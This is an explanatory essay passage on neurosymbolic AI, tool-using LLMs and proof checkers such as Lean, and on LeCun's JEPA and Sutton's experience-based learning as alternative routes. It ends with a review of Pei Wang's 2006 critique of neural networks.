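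Translation works better when the subject is narrow. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Nature that a network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the combined system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the combined system reached 92%. The meaning of "behind" is built into the program, so the network only has to learn what the objects look like.

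A third way to combine them is to have a network generate candidates and a program search through or check them. AlphaGo used its networks to choose which moves to examine further, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many for any program to examine. Stockfish, the best chess program, also combines a network with a search through legal moves.

The most common combination today is an LLM that writes code and runs it. Marcus's favourite example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Eight discs need 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes all 255 in only 8% of attempts. A program of a few lines gets every move right for any number of discs.

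Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that LLMs that had to write out every move solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed on larger ones. Another group showed that the models did much better when they could use code. In 2026, Marcus returned to the puzzle in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, citing it as evidence for hybrid systems. Using code also helps with any other problem that someone can turn into a program, including the visual puzzles researchers use to compare approaches.

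### One problem in the propose-and-check loop

Mathematics is the best test of the third arrangement, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, starting from 0. The loop might run as follows:

1. Someone writes the claim in Lean's language.
2. The network proposes induction, meaning a proof for n = 0 and then a proof that if the claim holds for any n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean accepts the plan and lists the two parts still to prove. The first is easy, because 0² + 0 = 0.
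3. For the second part, the network proposes rewriting (n + 1)² + (n + 1) as (n² + n) + (2n + 1). Lean rejects this, because the two sides are not equal.
4. The surrounding software passes the error message back to the network, which now proposes (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). Lean confirms that this is equal. The first bracket is even by assumption and the rest is a multiple of 2, so Lean accepts the proof.

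The network can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because Lean checks each attempted proof and accepts only correct ones. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to read every attempt.

Lean cannot check whether the claim in the first step is the one people care about. If someone had typed "for some n" instead of "for every n", proving the single case n = 0 would have been enough, and Lean would have accepted the proof. The same kind of loop can verify software, with the same weakness.

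### Results in mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, relied mainly on a symbolic program that derived everything it could from a diagram. When the program got stuck, a neural network suggested something to add to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the network suggests marking the midpoint of the third side. The program can then show that the two halves of the triangle are identical. AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, proposed proofs in Lean. After people translated the problems into formal language, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, took the two systems as a sign of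 what would replace chatbots.

A year later, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, working entirely in ordinary language and without a proof checker. This part of Marcus's forecast therefore failed even for the kind of problem that had inspired it.

Research mathematics since then provides examples with and without a checker. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of outside experts a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. An LLM produced the proof, and the proof checker Lean confirmed that each step follows.

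The committee's five physicists and mathematicians did the rest of the checking and meanwhile withheld the proof from publication. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) at first mainly compared the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that for such a problem, the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was initially slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean does not check whether earlier work is credited, and the committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work its construction relies on.

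An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 without guidance from a symbolic checker. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form at most five such pairs, when they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs cannot grow much faster than the number of points, and the model showed that it can. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Mathematicians then read and verified the proof and called the method clever and elegant.

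This shows that an LLM can make a major discovery without a checker to correct it along the way. But symbolic methods may still have contributed. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the model may have learned to reason carefully by itself through such training.

Credit can be even harder to divide when many agents work together. In September 2026, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the solution. According to The New York Times, they took 88 hours. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two human researchers were working on the same problem at the time, and that a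 dispute over credit followed. We can't tell from the number of agents alone how much of the solution came from the model, the software that organised the agents, or the people who chose what to try.

### Does using tools make a neural network neurosymbolic?

Marcus thinks the success of tools vindicates his view. By 2023, OpenAI had connected its LLMs to a purely symbolic program, an interpreter for the programming language Python. François Chollet, another machine learning researcher, agrees that this makes the combined system neurosymbolic, and says the same of AlphaGo. In 2025, xAI's new model Grok 4 scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without, and Marcus wrote that this result settled the matter. However, the tools for such exams usually include web search, which supplies facts, so the higher score doesn't show how much exact symbolic computation contributed.

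Marcus went further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), arguing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. He based this on leaked source code, which contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do by fixed rules. The code shows that the software around the model has many rules, but not how much they improve the results. Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, also has many such rules without being an advance in AI.

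The opposing view is that a network can learn to use symbols. Browning and LeCun wrote in 2022 that both sides agree human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but disagree about whether designers have to build this ability in. Marcus thinks they do, and that people are born with it. Browning and LeCun describe a rival theory, in which symbols are cultural inventions like maps and written numbers, and people use general abilities to learn them. If that is right, sending all reasoning through a built-in symbolic module would create a bottleneck. They added that researchers had been trying hybrids since the 1980s without finding a complete solution, but they did not want researchers to stop trying.

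An LLM that writes Python fits this second theory well. It learned the language from examples, as people do, and it uses an external tool when exactness matters, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Marcus can fairly reply that engineers built the Python interpreter by hand, rather than training it, and connected it to the network, which is the kind of addition Hinton had ridiculed.

Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. Marcus was right that symbolic parts would improve practical systems, and Hinton's comparison with the petrol engine has not held up well. But the success of symbolic tools doesn't support the stronger claim that a network needs a symbol manipulator inside it. The Olympiad results of 2025 and the unit distance result count against that claim, at least in mathematics. Whether networks can reliably combine familiar parts in new ways is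 a related question with its own evidence.

Richard Sutton objects to hybrids for another reason. He told Nature that the bitter lesson still applies, and that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This is a good argument against a hand-written list of facts about penguins, but a weaker one against Lean. People wrote Lean and its library of definitions, but its rules only determine what counts as a proof, not how to find one. Lean therefore becomes more useful as computation gets cheaper, because the network can attempt more proofs.

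The label "neurosymbolic" is of little help in choosing a design. If it covers every LLM that can run a program, it covers most leading AI products, and someone designing a new system still has to decide which symbolic parts are worth building.

### Removing one part at a time

A better way to judge what each part of a system contributes is to remove that part and see what the system can no longer do. DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry this way on 30 Olympiad geometry problems.

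| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic program alone | 14 |
| Symbolic program with additions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic program with additions suggested by hand-written rules | 18 |
| Symbolic program with its trained network (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The symbolic program alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, and adding the trained network raised the total to 25, so both parts contributed. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write the proofs itself. Other researchers later solved 21 by combining older symbolic methods, without a neural network. The network's contribution therefore looks smaller when the symbolic part is stronger, and a fair test should compare a hybrid with the best available version of each part.

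When an LLM uses Lean, the LLM finds proofs and Lean checks them. Lean's automatic methods can finish routine steps, but they would not find a proof like the one for Yang–Mills theory. The LLM can still find some major proofs without Lean, but mathematicians then have to check them line by line, which could take months for long proofs. In Chen's system, however, removing the solver improved accuracy, although it made the answers harder to trace.

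Three precautions would make the test more informative:

- The version without a tool should get as much computation as the full system, since the LLM could use it for more attempts.
- Testers should remove tools one at a time. This would show whether a higher exam score came from Python or from web search.
- If a checker also helped to train the model, removing it only at answer time will understate its contribution. Training a second model without the checker would give a better answer, but few organisations can afford to do that with a large model.

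The same test could settle Marcus's claim about Claude Code by running an old and a new model in both the full harness and a very simple one. Suppose the new model completes 60 of 100 programming tasks in the simple harness and 70 in the full one, while the old model completes 10 and 15. Most of the improvement would then come from the better model. Marcus would be right if the old model in the full harness did nearly as well as the new model.

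### Do separately built parts fit together?

Pei Wang objects that the parts of a hybrid almost never work together when they rest on different assumptions. He told Emerj that researchers had tried many times to combine such parts, and that the pieces did something reasonable only separately. He thinks designers cannot define the parts correctly without an idea of the whole.

A neural network can make mistakes when it translates a question into a symbolic system's language. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to write a question in Cyc's logical language about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The result looked right and at first amazed Cyc's staff, but it made the date the thing that was touching the blue object. The computer scientist Brandon Colelough concludes that simply joining a network to a symbolic engine is pointless. He wants a "conductor" that monitors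 the system's own reasoning and decides when to use each part.

Much of Wang's objection no longer holds, because LLMs regularly use Python and Lean even though different people built all three for different purposes. This works partly because Python and Lean accept text in a strict format and LLMs are trained on a great deal of code. Both programs also return error messages, so the LLM can correct a bad request and try again. Cyc might have returned an error if GPT-3 had broken its grammar, but a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning produces no error. Wang's objection still applies to such statements, and even for the Yang–Mills proof, experts had to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

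These systems are also closer to Wang's recommendation than the word "hybrid" suggests. He allows a unified system to use other techniques as long as they remain secondary to one consistent core. In an LLM with tools, that core is the trained network, which controls when to call a program and how to use the result. Wang would choose a different core, but the design otherwise follows his advice.

### Other options besides logic and neural networks

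Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in 2008 that there are many possible designs for AI besides logical systems, neural networks and mixtures of the two. The failure of one design is therefore weak evidence about which of the others will work. Supporters of neural networks had presented them as the alternative to logic, which made each failure of a logical system seem like evidence for neural networks.

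One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Suppose that 20% of parcels get wet, and that half of the wet parcels but only 5% of the dry ones arrive damaged. Of all parcels, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% are wet and damaged, and 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% are dry and damaged. If parcel 52 arrives damaged, the probability that it got wet is 10/14, or about 71%. People can read the diagram as easily as a set of rules, and a program can learn the probabilities from delivery records, but the method comes from probability theory, not from combining logic with neural networks.

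Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by people who proposed a hybrid as a solution, because a compromise between two methods need not be better than either. This applies to Marcus's argument too. Cyc's failure to learn by reading was weak evidence for neural networks, whereas their victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition was strong evidence because they outperformed their rivals. Likewise, an LLM's mistake is good evidence for a hybrid only if a hybrid gets the same problem right.

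## The case for world models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, are two of the best-known critics of LLMs. Both have spent their careers on machine learning and don't want to return to hand-written rules, but both think that learning mainly from human text is the wrong route to AGI. LeCun wants systems to learn from recordings of the physical world, while Sutton wants them to learn from the consequences of their own actions. Someone who has settled on neural networks therefore still has to choose what the networks should learn from.

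Both want machines to plan with a world model, which in this debate usually means a model that predicts what would happen if the machine took a given action. People also use the term for video generators and for whatever an LLM knows about its surroundings. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Critiques of World Models* that researchers disagree about what a world model is and how to build or evaluate one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cited in 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

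### Why LeCun wants machines to learn from video

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but says they will not lead to real intelligence. His argument starts from a difference between text and the physical world. Suppose a ball rolls onto a ridge and is equally likely to fall left or right. An LLM has a list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. A network that predicts the next picture can't do this, because nobody can list all possible pictures.

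If such a network has to output a single picture and is trained to minimise each pixel's squared error, its best answer is a faint ball on both sides. When a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at random. But they still have to fill in every leaf and shadow, and most of those details are unpredictable and irrelevant to where the ball goes. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, says that predicting the data itself has worked astonishingly well for language but works badly for much of what cameras and other sensors record.

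LeCun also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. By a rough calculation, the amounts of raw data are similar. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. The comparison doesn't show which is more useful, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the last, while text contains what people chose as worth writing down.

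### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network computes from a picture. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained on video and then used to control a robot arm. It works in five steps:

1. **Encode.** A network called the encoder turns pictures into encodings. For a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2 produces about 360,000 numbers. That is more than the picture itself contains, so the purpose is not to save space but to describe the scene in a more useful form.
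2. **Predict the encoding, not the pixels.** Training hides parts of a video, and a second network, the predictor, has to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. If the encoder leaves out the position of each leaf, the predictor never has to guess it.
3. **Avoid collapse.** The encoder could make prediction easy by giving every picture the same encoding, which would be useless. V-JEPA 2 therefore takes the correct answers from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the original's. Gradient descent treats these answers as fixed, so it can't reduce the error by changing them directly.
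4. **Add actions.** The developers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on videos of a robot. Given the current encoding and a movement of the arm, it predicts the next encoding.
5. **Plan.** A person supplies a picture of the goal. The system predicts the result of many possible movements and chooses the one whose predicted encoding is closest to the goal's.

For example, suppose an encoding had only two numbers and the goal's encoding were (5, 1). If the predicted encoding is (4, 0) after moving left and (2, 1) after moving up, the differences from the goal add up to 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 0 = 3, so the robot moves left. It then takes a new picture and plans again, which lets it correct a bad prediction before the error grows.

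### What JEPA has achieved with real robots

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of Internet video. They trained the predictor that takes actions into account on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failed attempts. They then tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, without any practice there.

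The arm always reached the position in the goal picture. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, while Octo, a robot network trained to imitate people, moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the arm's true success rate for moving the cup could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

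In one of the laboratories, they compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator adapted for planning. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possibilities. At those speeds, planning 18 movements would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never managed to move the cup or the box. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting encodings is more practical for planning, although a faster video generator could have evaluated more options. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites later work that attributes JEPA's success in planning to the combination of predicting encodings and taking actions into account.

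V-JEPA 2 had a good deal of help, though. For the moving tasks, people also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. Without them, reaching for the cup would look like a mistake, because the hand must first move away from its position in the final picture. Planning the whole sequence at once could avoid this, but there are far more possibilities to search. With ten options for each of 18 movements, there are 10¹⁸ sequences, compared with only three million in total for three separate stages of six movements.

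*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta, New York University and others, had the system find the stages itself. A second predictor, trained to predict several seconds ahead, plans a rough course to the goal. The first encoding it predicts becomes the target for the predictor that plans individual movements. The researchers also tested π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model that turns a camera picture and a written instruction directly into movements. Such models build on networks trained on images and text, so they are close relatives of LLMs.

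| System | What people supplied | Moved the cup | Moved the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 planner, one level | Final picture | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2 planner, two levels | Final picture | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5-DROID | Written instruction | 68% | 36% |

The two-level planner and π0.5-DROID did equally well with the cup, and the planner did better with the box. The planner had used only about 130 hours of robot data, about 1/77 as much as the systems it was compared with, which is encouraging for LeCun because robot data are expensive. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, because a picture shows exactly where the box should go and a short instruction may not.

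### AMI Labs since 2025

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which he described as a continuation of his research at Meta and New York University (Fortune, 2025). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported in March 2026 that the company planned to release its first models "quickly". In September, it was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

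Its research has moved faster. In 2022, LeCun proposed a JEPA that predicts at several timescales, but only as a concept (*VJEPA*, 2026). In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues from AMI Labs and several universities built one (*H-JEPA*, 2026). Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and has its own encodings. In a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, the higher levels kept the robot's position but gradually lost the pose of its legs. The researchers had not specified what to keep. The pose changes too fast to predict far ahead, so keeping it would have increased the prediction error at those levels.

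The robot reached the goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three. Planning in stages with the same encodings at every level succeeded a little over half as often as the three-level system. Measuring distance to the goal in the more abstract encodings, without planning in stages, succeeded in at most 22% of attempts. The three-level system's success in the maze therefore depended on both planning in stages and the more abstract encodings. More levels do not always help. A fourth reduced success to 63%, and a third made the system worse at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

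Zhang and colleagues also found a new kind of collapse in videos of real robots. The room stays the same throughout a video, so the easiest encoding to predict describes the room and ignores the robot. Plans made with such encodings were useless. To prevent this, the researchers trained the system to work out from two successive encodings what the robot had done in between, which is impossible if the encodings leave out the robot. The planned movements then came closer to those of human operators, but the researchers have so far tested the method only on recordings, not on a physical robot.

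### Sutton's argument that intelligence needs goals and consequences

Sutton would change more than the training data. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas a world model should predict what will happen. He said an LLM also doesn't learn from unexpected events that follow its response. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he says, no answer is better than another, so there is no way to check what the system supposedly knows.

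In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives a reward. Its knowledge consists of predictions about this stream of experience, such as "if I push this door, it will open". The agent can test each prediction by acting, so it can keep learning throughout its life without anyone labelling the results. Sutton thinks animals learn this way, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

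Patel replied that children imitate adults, and that an LLM trained on text gets enough answers right for reinforcement learning to work. He also pointed out that models trained by reinforcement learning have a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice it always had been, as he argued in *The Bitter Lesson*.

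Results in Go support Sutton on this point. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner, and practice games that are easy to run in large numbers. A robot that starts with random movements in a kitchen will do a lot of damage before it learns a useful task.

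Sutton's claim that LLMs have no goal no longer describes how companies train them. He treated mathematics as an exception, but companies now also use reinforcement learning for programming, where the model runs code and learns from the results. More training beforehand does not address his separate objection that an LLM's weights stay fixed while people use it.

### The Era of Experience and the Oak architecture

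In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton predicted that human data would become less important as agents learned mostly from data they generated themselves. Such agents would learn from long, continuous experience instead of short conversations, act through more than text, and plan in ways that need not resemble human reasoning. Their rewards would come from measured results rather than people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could use months of a user's sleep and heart rate data to learn which advice works.

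Their best example was AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Companies have since moved in this direction, but mostly by giving LLMs more tasks to practise on, which is closer to Patel's view than to Sutton's.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience while in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base the plan on their "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly, and it has to keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. They consider it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, because people have to decide which data to generate. Javed gives the example of a drone navigating by echoes, like a bat.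 Human experts would first have to work out what to simulate, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

The name Oak stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. In Sutton's outline, an agent in an unfamiliar house might proceed as follows:

1. It learns to recognise features of its experience that matter for its reward, such as whether a door is open.
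2. It sets itself the task of bringing about such a feature and learns an option for it, here opening the door.
3. It learns a model of what the option does, for instance that the door will be open a few seconds later.
4. It plans with whole options instead of single movements, and drops features and options that turn out to be useless.

Like H-JEPA, the plan uses predictions over longer periods, but the agent chooses its own intermediate goals in pursuit of a reward. The plan also depends on networks that can learn indefinitely and invent useful features, and building them is still a research problem. V-JEPA 2 would not satisfy Sutton, because it learned from recordings of what others did, is given its goals as pictures, and doesn't update its weights in use.

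Dreamer, a program that DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, is better evidence that Sutton's approach can work. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, by building a world model from its own play and practising inside that model. But people chose the rewards, one for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond.

### Do LLMs already contain world models?

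Patel told Sutton that LLMs have the best world models anyone has built. Two experiments with small networks show why this claim is hard to settle.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. They then trained a second network to work out the position of the discs from the transformer's internal numbers, which it did with about 98% accuracy. To check that the transformer used this information, they altered the numbers as if one disc had changed colour, and the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. At least in this simple game, learning to predict a text-like sequence had produced a model of the situation behind it.

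In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave valid routes nearly 100% of the time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell to 67%. The map they reconstructed from one network's answers contained streets that don't exist. Networks trained on random drives learned a more accurate map than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random drives include wrong turns and what follows them. This fits Sutton's view that a learner needs to see the consequences of many actions, and not only what experts do.

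In 2025, Vafa's group trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted their paths well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces between them, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A network can therefore predict accurately without learning the underlying rule, although the Othello result shows that it sometimes learns something close to it. Both of Vafa's experiments used small networks with a single kind of data, so they don't show how well a leading model in 2026 represents streets or gravity.

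Current models also learn from images and video, and they can use other programs. An LLM that needs to find a detour can use a navigation program, which has an exact map. No such program exists for folding a shirt, so this approach is less useful for robots than for route planning. LLMs can also be combined with LeCun's encoders. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM with 8 billion parameters, and the combination was among the best of its size at answering questions about videos. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun and Gary Marcus have said that they were criticising a "pure LLM". If so, their criticism applies to few of the systems that companies now sell, and the dispute is about which part of a system should be central.

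### What would separate the three views

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Supporters of LLMs can reply that the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how the world works, much as a network does in pretraining. A fair test would therefore allow any amount of pretraining but limit practice on the task itself. For example, each robot could get ten hours in an unfamiliar kitchen, with no remote operator and no new code, and then have to clear the table, load the dishwasher and wipe up a spill.

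If a robot controlled by a relative of an LLM did as well as the others, there would be little reason to replace LLMs as the core. LeCun would have the better case if systems that plan with a video-trained world model needed far fewer hours. Testing Sutton's view would then mean leaving the robots in the kitchen for a month. He expects a system with fixed weights to stop improving and an agent that learns from its own mistakes to keep getting better at using that kitchen.

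Robots in late 2026 are not close to passing. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that the biggest bottleneck was poor generalisation, meaning that robots do badly outside the conditions they trained for (文汇报, *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？*, 2026). Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed many millions of miles of driving, detailed maps and elaborate simulators. When asked about driving systems trained mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it.

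Companies have not settled on one kind of world model either. In November 2026, Runway released Praxis-1, a robot model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download and adapt. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) explains that the model predicts video and actions together, the approach LeCun advises against. The model's launch partners build a humanoid for heavy lifting, an industrial arm and a warehouse packing station, all for workplaces more predictable than a family kitchen.

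Some researchers are combining LeCun's approach with part of Sutton's. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, developed by Ying Wang with LeCun and others, that responds during planning when the world behaves differently than it did in training. For example, the light may have changed or an object may weigh less than expected.

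## Which of the faults found in neural networks in 2006 remain

Pei Wang's 2006 paper lists specific faults in neural networks, so it can serve as a checklist for judging their progress since. Wang presented it at a conference in Atlanta that May, six years before a network won the ImageNet competition. It criticized what he called the classical neural network, a fixed set of units that training adjusts until they turn each list of input numbers into the right list of output numbers.

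He granted such networks four strengths. They can recall a whole pattern from part of it, such as a customer's name from a smudged label. They also tolerate noise and damage, learn in any domain by the same method, and generalise to cases similar to those they have seen. All four strengths have held up in much larger networks. For example, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed in 2023 that a program could remove half the weights of a very large language model and slightly adjust the rest with very little loss of accuracy. A logic-based system that lost half its statements could no longer reach many of its conclusions.

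Apart from a complaint that people cannot easily explain what a network has learned, Wang's objections concern representation, learning and the system's overall objective.

| Objection in 2006 | What has changed | Main source of the repair | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input must fit one fixed space | Networks read token sequences of varying length | Network design | Mostly repaired |
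| Structured knowledge is hard to represent | Networks learn to recombine familiar parts | Training and scale, with help from tools | Much better, but without a guarantee |
| A network can't use its knowledge selectively | Attention and expert layers pick what is relevant | Network design | Mostly repaired |
| New learning erases old learning | Systems keep notes outside the network | Added parts | Open for the weights |
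| Learning is slow | Large models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt | Scale | Repaired in the prompt, not in the weights |
| Networks learn only from examples | Models follow instructions and learn from rewards | Training and scale | Repaired in the prompt, partly in the weights |
| Networks treat exceptions as noise | Large networks can memorise exceptions | Scale | Partly repaired |
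| Each input has one fixed output | Models sample, reason at length and act in a loop | Training and added parts | Repaired for the whole system |

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A classical network for processing invoices might have 20 inputs, with the amount in the first, the date in the second and so on. It could not take an invoice with a 21st item, or a different kind of document, such as a letter of complaint.

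An LLM avoids this restriction by reading a sequence of tokens, and the same network can process 20 tokens or 20,000. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. Designers can also cut a picture into small squares, or a recording into short slices, and compute an embedding for each piece. The set of possible tokens and the length of an embedding are still fixed, so a new kind of sensor needs an encoder and some further training, but this is a much smaller restriction than the one Wang described.

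Attention lets the network draw mostly on the relevant parts of its input. Suppose the text is "Parcel 51 is red. Parcel 52 is blue. The colour of parcel 52 is". At the last word, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. The better the match, the higher the token's score. If "blue" scores 3, "red" scores 0 and we ignore the other tokens, the standard formula gives "blue" a weight of e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95 and "red" a weight of 0.05. The network mixes information from the two tokens in those proportions, so its prediction depends almost entirely on "blue". If the last sentence were about parcel 51, the query would be different and would favour "red", although the network's learned parameters would be the same.

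Attention selects from the text the model is processing. In many large models, a small network also selects which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. Both repairs are part of the network itself and don't depend on outside tools.

### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument about structured knowledge. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the postman" also understands "the postman chased the dog". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules, but a network might learn one sentence and fail on the other. They argued that a network without symbolic structure doesn't explain why people's thoughts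 are systematic, while a network with such structure is only the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in an experiment published in 2018. In their artificial language, SCAN, a network translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the roughly 20,900 commands, the networks translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all kinds of commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". A person would immediately know what "jump twice" means, but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. The random split had not revealed this weakness because nearly every combination in its test set resembled one in the training set.

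In 2023, Lake and Baroni largely solved the problem by training an ordinary transformer differently. Each exercise used a new artificial language, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to infer what the words meant from a few examples, then combine them. On a test with invented words, it answered correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people, and made some of the same mistakes. It also got less than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong, but it still failed when the answer had to be longer than those it had practised.

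This result answers part of the 1988 argument, because a network without a built-in symbol system learned through practice to behave systematically. Pretraining on a large part of the Internet also gives an LLM a great deal of varied practice. But training does not guarantee systematicity the way a rule does, so one has to test for it.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple study, used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether reasoning models could keep following a simple pattern for a long time. Their performance began to collapse at seven or eight discs. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten discs, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. The study rejects lack of space as the explanation because the models had plenty of room left to write.

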